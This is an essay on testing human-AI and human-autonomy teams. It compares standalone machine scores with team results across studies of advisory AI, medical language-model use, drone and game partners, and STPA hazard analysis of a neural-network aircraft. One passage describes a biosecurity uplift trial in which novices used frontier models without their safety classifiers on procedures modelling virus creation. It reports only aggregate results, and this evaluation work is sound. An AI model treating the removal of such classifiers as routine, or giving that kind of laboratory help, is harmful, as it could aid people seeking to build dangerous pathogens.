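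Engineers tried most of these stages on a small satellite controlled by a neural network. The network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Tests with the flight processor showed that the software sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that it calculated some commands wrongly. The engineers fixed these faults on the ground. In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target when the Sun came too close, much as it had in the ground tests.

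This is good evidence that standalone tests can predict how a machine will behave when it works alone. But it comes from one satellite, and the engineers compared the results after the flight, when they could run the ground simulations from the satellite's actual starting conditions.

Hobbs and colleagues put tests with people after all the other ground tests. Designers would use them to study how operators set limits on the software and how control passes between the two, and to measure operators' workload and situation awareness. But they also recommend testing the interface early, while designers can still change the prototype. Hobbs and colleagues report no such tests for the satellite and leave methods for verifying collaboration to future work.

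### Budgets and final decisions

Supporters of either approach could accept testing the machine first and then adding people, but they would still disagree about how much to spend on each stage. Suppose the rescue programme can afford either 2,000 more drone flights or 20 more full rescues, each of which includes one flight. If a fault in the drone appears once in 500 flights, the extra flights have a 98% chance of revealing it, and the rescues have a 4% chance. If medics misread the drone's reports in one rescue out of five, the rescues have a 99% chance of revealing the problem, and the flights have no chance. The programme has to divide its budget before it knows which problem it has.

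The timing of team tests is also a compromise. Kulveit and colleagues save money by reserving most tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. By then, changing how the drone reports survivors may be expensive, so Hobbs and colleagues want people involved earlier.

A final decision is hardest when the two kinds of test disagree. The drone might meet every requirement by itself, while teams that use it treat too few casualties. Its developer could argue that the drone works and the medics need more training. A supporter of team tests would answer that medics like these will use the drone, so the team's result should decide. In the opposite case, the drone misses people under concrete, but careful medics find them and the team passes. An official who trusts the standalone result would reject the drone because the next medics may be less careful. The Department of Defense's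 manual sets no pass mark for teams, so the official who approves the system has to decide which result counts.

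## Does the machine's own score predict the team's result?

The machine that scores best alone may not make the best team, so standalone and team tests may favour different machines. In an invented example, machine A is right in 90% of cases, and nobody can tell which of its answers are wrong. Machine B is right in only 86%, but most of its errors occur in one kind of case, which users can recognise. Each machine works with a person who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case.

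| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the ordinary four-fifths of cases | 90% | 97.5% |
| Right in the recognisable fifth | 90% | 40% |
| Machine alone, all cases | 90% | 86% |
| Machine and person together | 90% | 94% |

With Machine B, the person takes over the recognisable fifth and gets 80% of it right:

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 94%

With Machine A, she cannot tell which answers are wrong, and the machine is better than she is on every kind of case, so the best she can do is accept all its answers.

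B's advantage depends on the person recognising the difficult cases and getting them right. If she recognises only half of them, or gets only 60% of them right, B's team also drops to 90%. A tester who knows only each machine's overall accuracy doesn't know where its errors fall or what the person will do about them. More detailed standalone tests could reveal where the errors fall, but not what the person will do about them.

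### The most accurate adviser

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modeled the problem mathematically. An AI system recommends a decision and reports how confident it is. The user can accept the recommendation or ignore it and solve the case herself. A correct decision adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts β points. Solving the case herself also subtracts λ points for the user's effort, whatever the result.

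Suppose the system is right with probability *h*, which matches its reported confidence, and the user is right with probability *a*. Her average payoffs are:

- accept: *h* − (1 − *h*)β
- solve: *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

*h* ≥ *a* − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose the user is always right when she solves a case herself, and the team loses half a point for her effort and one point for a mistake. The threshold for accepting the system's answer is then 75%. If an engineer improves the system from 50% to 70% accuracy on its hardest cases, its benchmark score rises but the team's result does not change, because the user still solves those cases herself. An improvement on cases where she accepts the system's answer would count in full toward the team's result.

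Accounting for the person's effort can also reverse the ranking of the two invented machines. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, A's team averages 0.80 points per case and B's team averages 0.88 before effort is counted. The person on B's team solves a fifth of the cases, so deducting λ points for each one lowers that team's average by 0.2λ. A's team does better if λ is more than 0.4. A medic with plenty of time might want Machine B, while a medic with a queue of casualties might be better off with Machine A.

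Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff and compared them with models trained in the usual way. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, the new method cut a simple model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's realised payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the new method lowered the realised payoff with both types of model they tried. Most of the improvements on real data were in *expected* payoff, which depends on the model's confidence in the correct answer as well as on whether its answer was right.

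The paper therefore demonstrates that the most accurate machine may not be the best partner, but on its real data the model trained in the usual way produced better results. The experiments had no human participants. They simulated the user with a formula that always chose the most profitable option and treated the system's confidence as accurate. Because this simulated user had no difficulty predicting complex models, the experiments could not show that greater accuracy can hurt a team when people do have that difficulty, although Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal's work as empirical evidence for this.

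### Better than the person, or better than both

In experiments with real people, a team's success depends on what its score is compared with. Researchers call it *human augmentation* when the team does better than the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* when it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Both invented teams beat the person's 80%, but only B's team also beats its machine.

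*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both standards to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis combined 370 results using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

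| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was the better member | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was the better member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. In the last two rows, which are the most useful to a tester, teams tended to beat both members when the person was stronger and to do worse than the AI when the AI was stronger.

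An experiment by Cabrera and co-authors shows that the machine's score alone may be a poor predictor of the team's result. They used the same experimental design for several tasks and gave people an equally accurate AI in each.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, but the human-AI team was right 69% of the time in the hotel-review task and 90% in the other. The hotel-review team beat the person alone by 14 points but would have scored four points more by accepting every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

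Medical experiments have found similar losses. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone in both cases. In another, a language model helped physicians only slightly with diagnosis, and the model alone did better than physicians using it.

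A manager who is free to choose among the person, the machine and the team should compare the team with its better member. But if law or policy requires a person to make the decision, comparing the team with the person alone is more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person who prevents rare and very serious errors may be worth including even if she lowers average accuracy, a benefit that a score based on accuracy alone would not show.

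The meta-analysis is limited as evidence about human-autonomy teams. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI, so most of the evidence is about AI advice. The selection rules also excluded tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, which would leave out many of the teams that interest military testers, such as Cooke's drone crew.

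About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In the 34 results from creative tasks, such as producing text or images, teams beat their better member by an average of 0.19. That gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. The experiments varied so much that the average does not reliably predict how any particular team will do.

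Publication bias probably makes teams look better than they should in the comparison with the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if the team had beaten the person, and they did not correct for this. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better member, and that result barely changed when they left out any single experiment. Inexperience may explain some of the teams' losses. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report that only 10 of the 74 papers told participants whether their answers had been right.

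### Losses between the model and its user

Bean and colleagues found a much larger gap when members of the public used language models for medical decisions. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of patients and imagined facing the situation at home. They listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever help they normally would. Each group produced 600 answers.

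When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who worked without a language model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well on this as the people using the models.

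In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models named about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers were barely better, with 39% of the conditions they listed correct.

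Some of the gap exists because the standalone test was easier. The models received a complete description, written by doctors who knew which details mattered, while users had to decide what to mention. A standalone test with incomplete descriptions would probably have produced a lower and more realistic score.

The models' solo scores also did not clearly predict which model would help its users most. A correct ranking would be useful even if the scores themselves were too high. GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases by itself and Llama 3 in 48.8%, yet neither model's users differed reliably from the control group. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming relevant conditions alone and mentioned them most often in conversation, although the differences in conversation were within the margin of error.

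Two common substitutes for human testing predicted people's results little better. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' scores for naming conditions had no relationship to those of real people, and their scores for choosing a course of action had a weak one. This supports the earlier warning from Kulveit and colleagues that simulated users are suitable mainly for early screening.

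The participants were not ill and had little at stake, so real patients might explain their symptoms more carefully, or less carefully if they were frightened. The models are also old by the field's standards. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. A newer model might recover some of the missing symptoms by asking better questions, but more knowledge alone might not be enough.

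*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a task that also required practical skill. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, over 39 four-hour sessions, on procedures that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks.

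Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

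The trial compared two groups of people, so it can show whether the models helped but not whether a team beat its better member. A language model cannot be scored alone on a task that requires hands. Despite their impressive benchmark results, the models did not greatly increase the amount of laboratory work people completed. Kulveit and colleagues warned that testing only the AI would greatly underestimate the danger from misuse. In this case, anyone relying on the benchmarks would more likely have overestimated it, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

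### Partners that act for themselves

In the experiments with advice, the person could ignore the machine, but when both act, the machine can get in the person's way even if it makes no mistakes. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2015), in *RT4T*, studied this with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each controlled a robot, and together they had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Neither could see the other or look into a room without entering it.

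Each of 24 students played four versions of the game:

1. The person made every decision and started every action for both robots.
2. The agent carried out most actions, but the person still made the decisions.
3. The agent also chose which room to search.
4. The agent also decided whether to look for a block or deliver one, which made it fully autonomous.

The researchers designed the agent to act efficiently and to remember everything it had seen. The fourth version would presumably have scored highest in a standalone test, since it was the only one that could do the whole job without instructions.

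As autonomy increased, people had less work directing the agent but found it harder to tell what it was doing. In the fourth version, the two robots more often carried blocks of the same colour at the same time, which wasted effort because the team needed only one of each. The agent also blocked the person's way into rooms more often. Most participants (63%) said the third version produced the best team, while 17% chose the fourth.

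The effect on speed was less clear. Average completion times improved and then worsened as autonomy rose, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). The researchers also point out that the fourth version was not the fastest for 83% of participants, but with four versions that figure would be about 75% even if autonomy made no difference. The experiment is good evidence that a more capable agent can make coordination worse, but weak evidence that it makes the team slower. There was also no sign that full autonomy made the team faster, even though the agent spent far less time idle.

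The agent reported only when it had finished an assigned task, which may have been part of the trouble. In a separate experiment, Johnson and colleagues let all-human teams talk freely, and about 60% of their communication was updates on where blocks were and how the work was going. The agent sent no such updates, and a test of how well it collected blocks alone would not have penalised it for that.

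A similar problem arises in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what to play from a limited number of hints. Developers often train software by having it play with copies of itself, so it can score highly using conventions that a human partner does not know. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that learning programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

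According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), learning programs had slightly overtaken programs with hand-written rules when playing with copies of themselves, but people still regarded the rule-based ones as better teammates. A developer who ranked the programs by those scores would therefore not have found the partners that people preferred, although people might still score well with a partner they dislike. The best rule-based program averaged 15 points with human partners, while pairs of people on a popular website averaged 17.

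Kulveit and colleagues describe Hanabi more favorably, crediting a 2021 study by Siu and co-authors with "creative breakthroughs" between people and AI. It is hard to take this as typical of the game, given people's preference for rule-based partners. Their other game example, the cooking game Overcooked, is more directly relevant to scores. Carroll and co-authors found that agents trained for cooperative play scored far higher with people than agents trained only with copies of themselves did.

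### Changing only the person's role

Teams with the same machine can also do well or badly depending on how the person and the machine divide the work. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) examines this in a simulation of a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone films the road ahead, a person or an AI judges whether it is clear, and either the person or the AI chooses the route. The AI is faster than the person but less consistent, because its accuracy varies a lot between types of terrain.

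The researchers kept the technical performance constant and changed how the person and the AI worked together. In one arrangement, each classified the terrain they were better at. In another, a person had to approve the AI's classifications, and in a third, the AI could overrule the person if it was much more confident. These changes significantly affected how long the crossing took and how many mines the vehicle hit. Some arrangements produced results outside the range between the person's solo result and the AI's, so a tester could not have used those two results as limits on the team's performance.

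The best arrangement also depended on the surroundings. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others.

The study used sets of rules to simulate people. One simulated person became more suspicious after each consecutive road classed as clear, while another checked the AI less after every correct decision and more after the vehicle hit a mine. Real operators might behave quite differently, so the simulation shows that a person's role could matter a great deal while the machine stays the same, but not how much it matters with real crews.

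Kulveit and colleagues describe an experiment with real people that supports the same conclusion. Chen and Chan had people use language models for creative writing in two ways. When the model commented on what people had written, non-experts came closer to the quality of experts. When the model wrote most of the text, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to its draft. A single score for the model could not have predicted both results. Evaluators would have needed to know who was using the model and what for.

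### When the solo score was a good guide

These findings do not make standalone scores useless. Most of the experiments tested only one machine or one level of accuracy, so they can show that a team scored lower than its machine, but not that a better machine would have made the team worse. To test that, researchers would have to give similar people several machines of different quality for the same task. Bean and colleagues came closest by testing three models, but the differences between the models' users were too small to support a firm ranking.

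The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some support for using solo scores. In experiments where the AI was better than the person, adding the AI raised the person's performance by an average of 0.74, a larger gain than in experiments where the person was better. If a person has to stay in charge, a machine that outperforms her is therefore likely to help her more than one that doesn't, even though the team will often do worse than the machine alone. This is weaker evidence than a trial that changed only the machine's accuracy, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

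The more accurate model also produced the better team result on the four real datasets used by Bansal and colleagues. Solo accuracy is most likely to be a reliable guide in settings like this, where the machine gives a complete answer and the user only accepts or rejects it. But the result came from a simulated user who never misread the machine's confidence. With real users, a tester would also have to check that they understood the answer and relied on it in the right cases.

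A narrower standalone test may predict more than a broad benchmark. In the laboratory trial, the models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet, a difference just short of statistical significance. In another task, molecular cloning, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Testing the models alone on that specific task would probably have revealed the problem before any novice entered the laboratory. A high score for general biological knowledge was little indication of it.

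## Which features of teamwork a test should measure

A team can score well on a mission despite having a weak member, so testers have to record more than the result. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, including situation awareness, trust, communication and role clarity. A tester with a limited budget needs to know which of these can be measured reliably and which affect the result.

### IDA's three levels

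Wojton and colleagues sort possible measures into three levels: *capability* (what the team brings to the test), *interaction* (what happens between its members) and *performance* (what results). The scheme follows military doctrine, in which commanders decide how to use their means to achieve their ends. Testers apply each level to the team, the human and the machine, which for the rescue team might look like this:

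| | Team | Medic | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether everyone knows who can call off a search, and whether the drone's map is compatible with the medic's | Her training, her fitness and what she knows about the drone | Its sensors, its map and its rules for setting priorities |
| Interaction | Whether members pass on accurate locations, and take over work when one of them has too much | Her awareness, trust, attention and fatigue | Its estimate of the situation, and how much battery power it has to spare |
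| Performance | How many casualties the team treats, how soon, and in what order | The quality and speed of her decisions | How many survivors it misses, and how long each search takes |

Testers can examine much of the first row before the mission starts by questioning the medic and inspecting the drone, but they can fill in the second row only during the mission. Measures in the team column also require at least two members to participate actively, so no standalone test can provide them.

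At the capability level, Wojton and colleagues expect team members' knowledge to be compatible enough for them to support each other, but do not expect them to know the same things. The medic and the drone should both put a casualty who is bleeding heavily ahead of one with a broken wrist. But the medic need not understand how the drone plans its route, and the drone needs no information about how to stop bleeding.

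For some measures, a higher score isn't clearly better or worse. *Intervention*, for example, is how much members step into each other's work. According to research that Wojton and colleagues cite, a moderate amount improves a team's performance and too much harms it. If the medic overrides the robot six times in an hour, the tester can't tell from the count whether she corrected six mistakes or got in its way.

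The framework contains about 70 measures, 25 of them for the team. Wojton and colleagues offer it for testers to choose from, and do not rank the measures by importance. Recording every measure would be expensive and would produce misleading results. Suppose testers ran 20 rescues and compared all 70 measures with the number of casualties treated. Even if none of the measures were related to that number, three or four would probably look statistically significant at the usual 5% level, since 70 × 0.05 = 3.5.

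### The Department of Defense's shorter list

The Department of Defense gives developmental testers a shorter list in its 2025 guidebook. The list has three groups: methods for settling who has authority and how control changes hands, measures of situation awareness, and measures of collaboration and communication. Most of these belong to IDA's first two levels. To measure results, the Department suggests accuracy, response time and how well the team carried out the commander's intent.

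The two lists treat the operator's condition differently. Wojton and colleagues list workload and fatigue among the things to record. The Department wants tests to account for stress, workload and fatigue so that testers can find out whether performance stays stable as these change. A tester who only recorded the medics' fatigue might find that tired medics treated fewer people, but harder rescues could explain both. Testing the same medics at the start and end of a shift, on rescues of similar difficulty, would give much better evidence of whether fatigue caused the difference.

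The Department also recommends standard metrics for situation awareness and role clarity, so that testers can compare evaluations. Yet it warns that validating metrics for awareness, role clarity and trust will take significant investment and specialist staff. It adds that its methods assume people respond predictably, which they may not do under stress. A programme that adopts a standard questionnaire today would therefore get comparable scores before anyone had established what those scores mean for a team that includes a machine.

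### Situation awareness

A tester can measure a person's situation awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, hiding the displays and asking questions. The tester might ask the medic where the robot is, how badly hurt its casualty is, and when the two of them will reach her. These questions cover the perception, comprehension and projection in Endsley's definition, and the tester can check the answers against the simulator's records. This is more objective than asking the medic how aware she felt, because people do not know what they have missed.

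The method needs a task that can be paused, which rules out most live rescues. Freezing also interrupts the work, and after the first few questions the medic may start memorising the robot's position, which she would normally look up. Deciding what she ought to know is also difficult. If the robot reliably warns her when its battery is low, she can do her job without knowing the battery level, and a wrong answer about it would not reveal a weakness in the team.

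Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, judged a team's awareness by its actions instead. In their drone simulation, they introduced "roadblocks", such as an unexpected target or a break in communication between two members, and recorded whether the team noticed and dealt with the problem. Ideally, only the members who had to be involved would respond. In a similar test of the rescue team, evaluators might cut the link between the drone and the robot and record who noticed.

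This method can also fail. In an experiment with 20 teams that communicated by text chat, participants mostly didn't notice the breaks in communication, because people using chat don't expect an immediate reply. The researchers did not report the awareness results. In a later experiment, each roadblock appeared only when the aircraft reached a certain place, so some teams met fewer roadblocks than others. Actions depend on ability as well as awareness. A medic who sees that the robot has stalled but can't restart it would look the same as one who never noticed.

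### Trust

A tester has to watch what people do to find out whether they rely on the machine, because a trust questionnaire, though quick, measures only what they think of it. For the rescue team, the tester would log each time the medic accepts the drone's "all clear" or asks for another search, then check whether the drone was right.

The overall acceptance rate is not enough to show that trust is calibrated. Suppose the drone gives 100 all-clears and is right about 90 of them.

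| | Correct all-clears accepted (of 90) | Wrong all-clears accepted (of 10) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Medic B | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Both medics accept 90% of the reports, which matches the drone's overall reliability. Medic A has perfect calibration, but Medic B is no better than chance at spotting a wrong report. Even this measure can mislead, because a medic with a queue of casualties may accept a report she doubts for lack of time to check it.

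People's opinions of a partner can also depend on what testers tell them about it. In the 20-team experiment, Cooke and colleagues told the navigators and photographers in half the teams that their pilot was a computer, and told the others that the pilot was a person at another site. In fact, every pilot was a human volunteer in a separate room. Participants who were told the pilot was a computer agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member and that they would want the same pilot again. The two groups' average mission scores were almost identical, at 256 and 259.

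The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the label probably caused the difference in opinion. But the questions were about liking more than trust. In addition, 90% of those who had heard that the pilot was a computer later said they had suspected a human, though Cooke and colleagues think the wording of that question led some of them to say so. The result doesn't refute Groom and Nass's warning that people react badly when a robot can't fill a human role, since this "computer" could do everything a person could.

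An Army trial shows how much a tester can miss by looking only at scores. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside a modified armoured vehicle. Each robotic vehicle had an operator and a gunner. Four of these crews went through seven scored engagements, each worth up to 100 points, and needed 70 to qualify in an engagement.

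Three crews scored at least 600 out of 700. The fourth, which had the least experience, scored 299 because it was slow to identify and hit targets. The crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements, which seems like a fairly successful test of a human-autonomy team.

But the soldiers did many of the tasks by hand, even after substantial training with the technology. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, operators rated their robotic vehicle's trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. In discussions afterwards, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability. The displays had technical faults, and the Army had limited the vehicle's speed in autonomous mode. The gunnery scores are therefore only weak evidence that the autonomy helped the crews, though they do support the conclusion that the crews could shoot well.

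Brewer and colleagues describe some soldiers' trust as less than optimal and expect it to rise as the systems improve. But the technology was at an early stage, so the soldiers may have been right to be cautious. To judge whether they trusted it too little, testers would have needed to know how often the autonomous functions worked when the soldiers used them. Persuading a crew to trust an unreliable vehicle would raise the crew's trust score on the questionnaire but could make the team worse.

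The gunners also gave the vehicle's autonomous abilities a low average rating of 2.00, although they did not use its autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners. A tester who treated the operators' and gunners' ratings as independent evidence might therefore be counting an operator's experience twice.

### Communication

Researchers often measure communication by counting how much information team members *push* (offer before anyone asks) and *pull* (request). For example, a robot pushes information when it reports that it is two minutes away, and a medic pulls information when they have to ask where the robot is.

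In the 20-team experiment, members volunteered more updates about their own status as the missions went on. Their questions about other people's status fell from an average of 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, although this decline could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The number of messages alone was less informative. Teams that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower (*r* = −0.34), but with only 20 teams this relationship was not reliable. A team may send few messages because it is working smoothly or because its members have given up on one another.

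Timing matters as well as quantity. Cooke and colleagues express the timing of the drone team's three exchanges at each target as a coordination score, κ:

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Here *I*, *N* and *F* are the times of the navigator's information, the negotiation between pilot and photographer, and the photographer's feedback. If the three events come at 60, 120 and 150 seconds, the score is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. If the navigator sends the information at 130 seconds, after the others have negotiated, the score falls to 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means the information arrived too late to help with the negotiation.

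Above 1, a higher coordination score is not necessarily better. In another experiment, Cooke and colleagues had ten teams speak through headsets and ten use text chat. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open typed messages, and the text teams had lower coordination scores. Because the two groups' mission scores did not differ significantly, the researchers concluded only that the groups coordinated differently. If a rescue programme replaced its radios with text messages, its coordination score might change a great deal even if it saved the same number of people.

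Testers should also be wary of general ratings of how well a team communicates. In the experiment with the software pilot, two observers independently sorted messages into categories, such as status updates and repeated requests, and rated the quality of the teamwork at each target from 1 to 5. They agreed much more on the categories than on the ratings, scoring 0.77 and 0.36 respectively on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

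Software can count words without any observers. Brewer and colleagues used it on transcripts of four gunnery runs and found that words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", generally made up 6% to 8% of what crews said. The figure was about 4% in the run with the lowest score, and is about 2.7% in ordinary language. They suggest that these words may indicate how well a crew is working. But four transcripts are very few, and a crew that is slow to find targets has less to describe, so using fewer of these words could be a result of poor performance rather than a cause.

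### Roles and handovers

Role clarity is easiest to test when control passes between the person and the machine. A tester can log which one is in control, ask the person who she thinks is in control, and count the mismatches. The most dangerous mismatch is one in which each is waiting for the other to act. Since this may happen only under unusual conditions, testers need a way to find those conditions before a team flies.

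Engineers did this before flying an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, with neural networks trained by trial and error in simulation. The first such flight took place in July 2023. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain how the test team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way of finding hazards that treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

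1. Decide which losses and hazards the team wants to prevent.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to mistime it, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each dangerous command could come about.

Bowers and Thomas illustrate the method with an uncrewed aircraft landing on a carrier. The software estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude and aborts the landing because the estimate is too high, even though fuel is low. The remote operator has a report that the surface wind is acceptable, so he expects the aircraft to land and doesn't order it to. The danger comes from the difference between his understanding of the situation and the software's model of it. No component has broken, and his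 decision is reasonable given the information he has.

For the XQ-58A, the analysts assumed that the neural network could do anything at any time. They looked at how it interacted with the aircraft's safety software and with four people: the remote pilot, the operator of the autonomy software, the test conductor and the pilot of a nearby chase aircraft. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing. His display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control in that mode. The paper's abstract, in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, calls this kind of confusion at a handover potentially catastrophic. The analysts also found new risks in a scripted manoeuvre that designers had added to make the handover safer.

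According to the Department of Defense, the analysis uncovered 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The programme had already completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, which had missed these problems. Not all of the problems involved teamwork. For example, the aircraft's software limited each of the network's commands separately, but did not prevent dangerous combinations of commands that were individually within the limits.

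The number of issues also doesn't measure how many accidents the changes prevented. STPA doesn't estimate how likely or severe a failure would be, and the Department warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts. Its advantage is speed. The team's three sessions took 11 days in total, including training. For the rescue team, a similar analysis might identify a moment when the medic thinks the robot is waiting for her, but it is actually waiting for the drone. Testers could then stage that moment in a full rescue and see whether the team recovers.

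Because the design was already fixed when Bowers and Thomas began their analysis, the team had to handle some problems through extra test procedures, which the two call heavy-handed. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis while engineers can still change the system, for instance by giving the pilot a clear display of who is flying.

### Shared knowledge or interaction

The choice among these measures depends partly on a theory of why some teams do better than others. One theory is that a team succeeds because its members have shared, or at least compatible, knowledge. Brewer and colleagues rely on this idea when they argue that crew members with a shared mental model of their task and roles can better anticipate one another's needs. A tester who accepts this theory would question the members before a mission and compare their answers.

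Cooke and her colleagues proposed another theory, *interactive team cognition*. They regard a team's thinking as something its members do together, mostly by communicating, rather than a collection of what each of them knows. In their view, this thinking depends on the context, and researchers should study it by measuring the team as a whole. A team could have all the knowledge it needs and still fail because nobody passed it on in time, so on this view a tester learns more from the team's message log than from quizzing its members.

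The theories lead to different tests of a machine. It is hard to compare what a medic knows with what a neural network knows, but a tester can compare the messages they send without settling what either understands. However, the tester can't log those messages until the team works together, while a test of shared knowledge can happen earlier and takes little effort.

To measure shared knowledge, Cooke and colleagues asked each member of the 20 teams how closely pairs of terms were related, such as altitude and airspeed, or focus and zoom. Software turned each member's answers into a network of linked terms, and the researchers calculated how many links the members had in common. Average team scores rose from 174 to 268 between the first and fifth missions, but neither the similarity nor the accuracy of the members' networks changed significantly. The teams evidently learned something that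 this measure did not detect.

A study of 39 three-person teams produced similar evidence. The teams returned to the drone simulation after a break of several weeks, some with the same partners and some with new ones. Cooke reports that the teams' knowledge did not change over the break, but interaction improved in teams with new partners. She takes this as support for the interaction theory, because shared knowledge could not explain the improvement.

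But the same study suggests that interaction doesn't reliably predict performance. The teams with new partners performed worse after the break, even though their interaction improved. A tester who had measured only their interaction would have expected them to perform better.

The evidence against shared knowledge is limited too. All the members had trained on the task beforehand, which may have left little room for their knowledge of it to grow. Rating how focus relates to zoom also doesn't measure whether the photographer knows that this pilot tends to climb late. Cooke and colleagues collected data on knowledge of teamwork in the 20-team experiment, but couldn't report it because of problems with the data. Cooke herself includes shared knowledge of goals and the current situation among the features of effective teams. The experiments give testers a good reason to record interaction, but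 not a strong reason to stop asking what people know.

### What the software pilot changed

The experiment with Cooke's software pilot allows a comparison of measures at several levels. Cooke and colleagues report these averages for teams whose pilot was the software, a volunteer or the scripted experimenter:

| Measure | Software pilot | Volunteer | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
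| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork, rated 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The software scored well below the volunteers as a pilot, but its teams' mission scores did not differ significantly from those of the volunteers' teams. Testers who recorded only the mission score would have missed both the software's weakness and its teams' lower efficiency at each target. This supports the advice from Wojton and colleagues to measure the members as well as the team.

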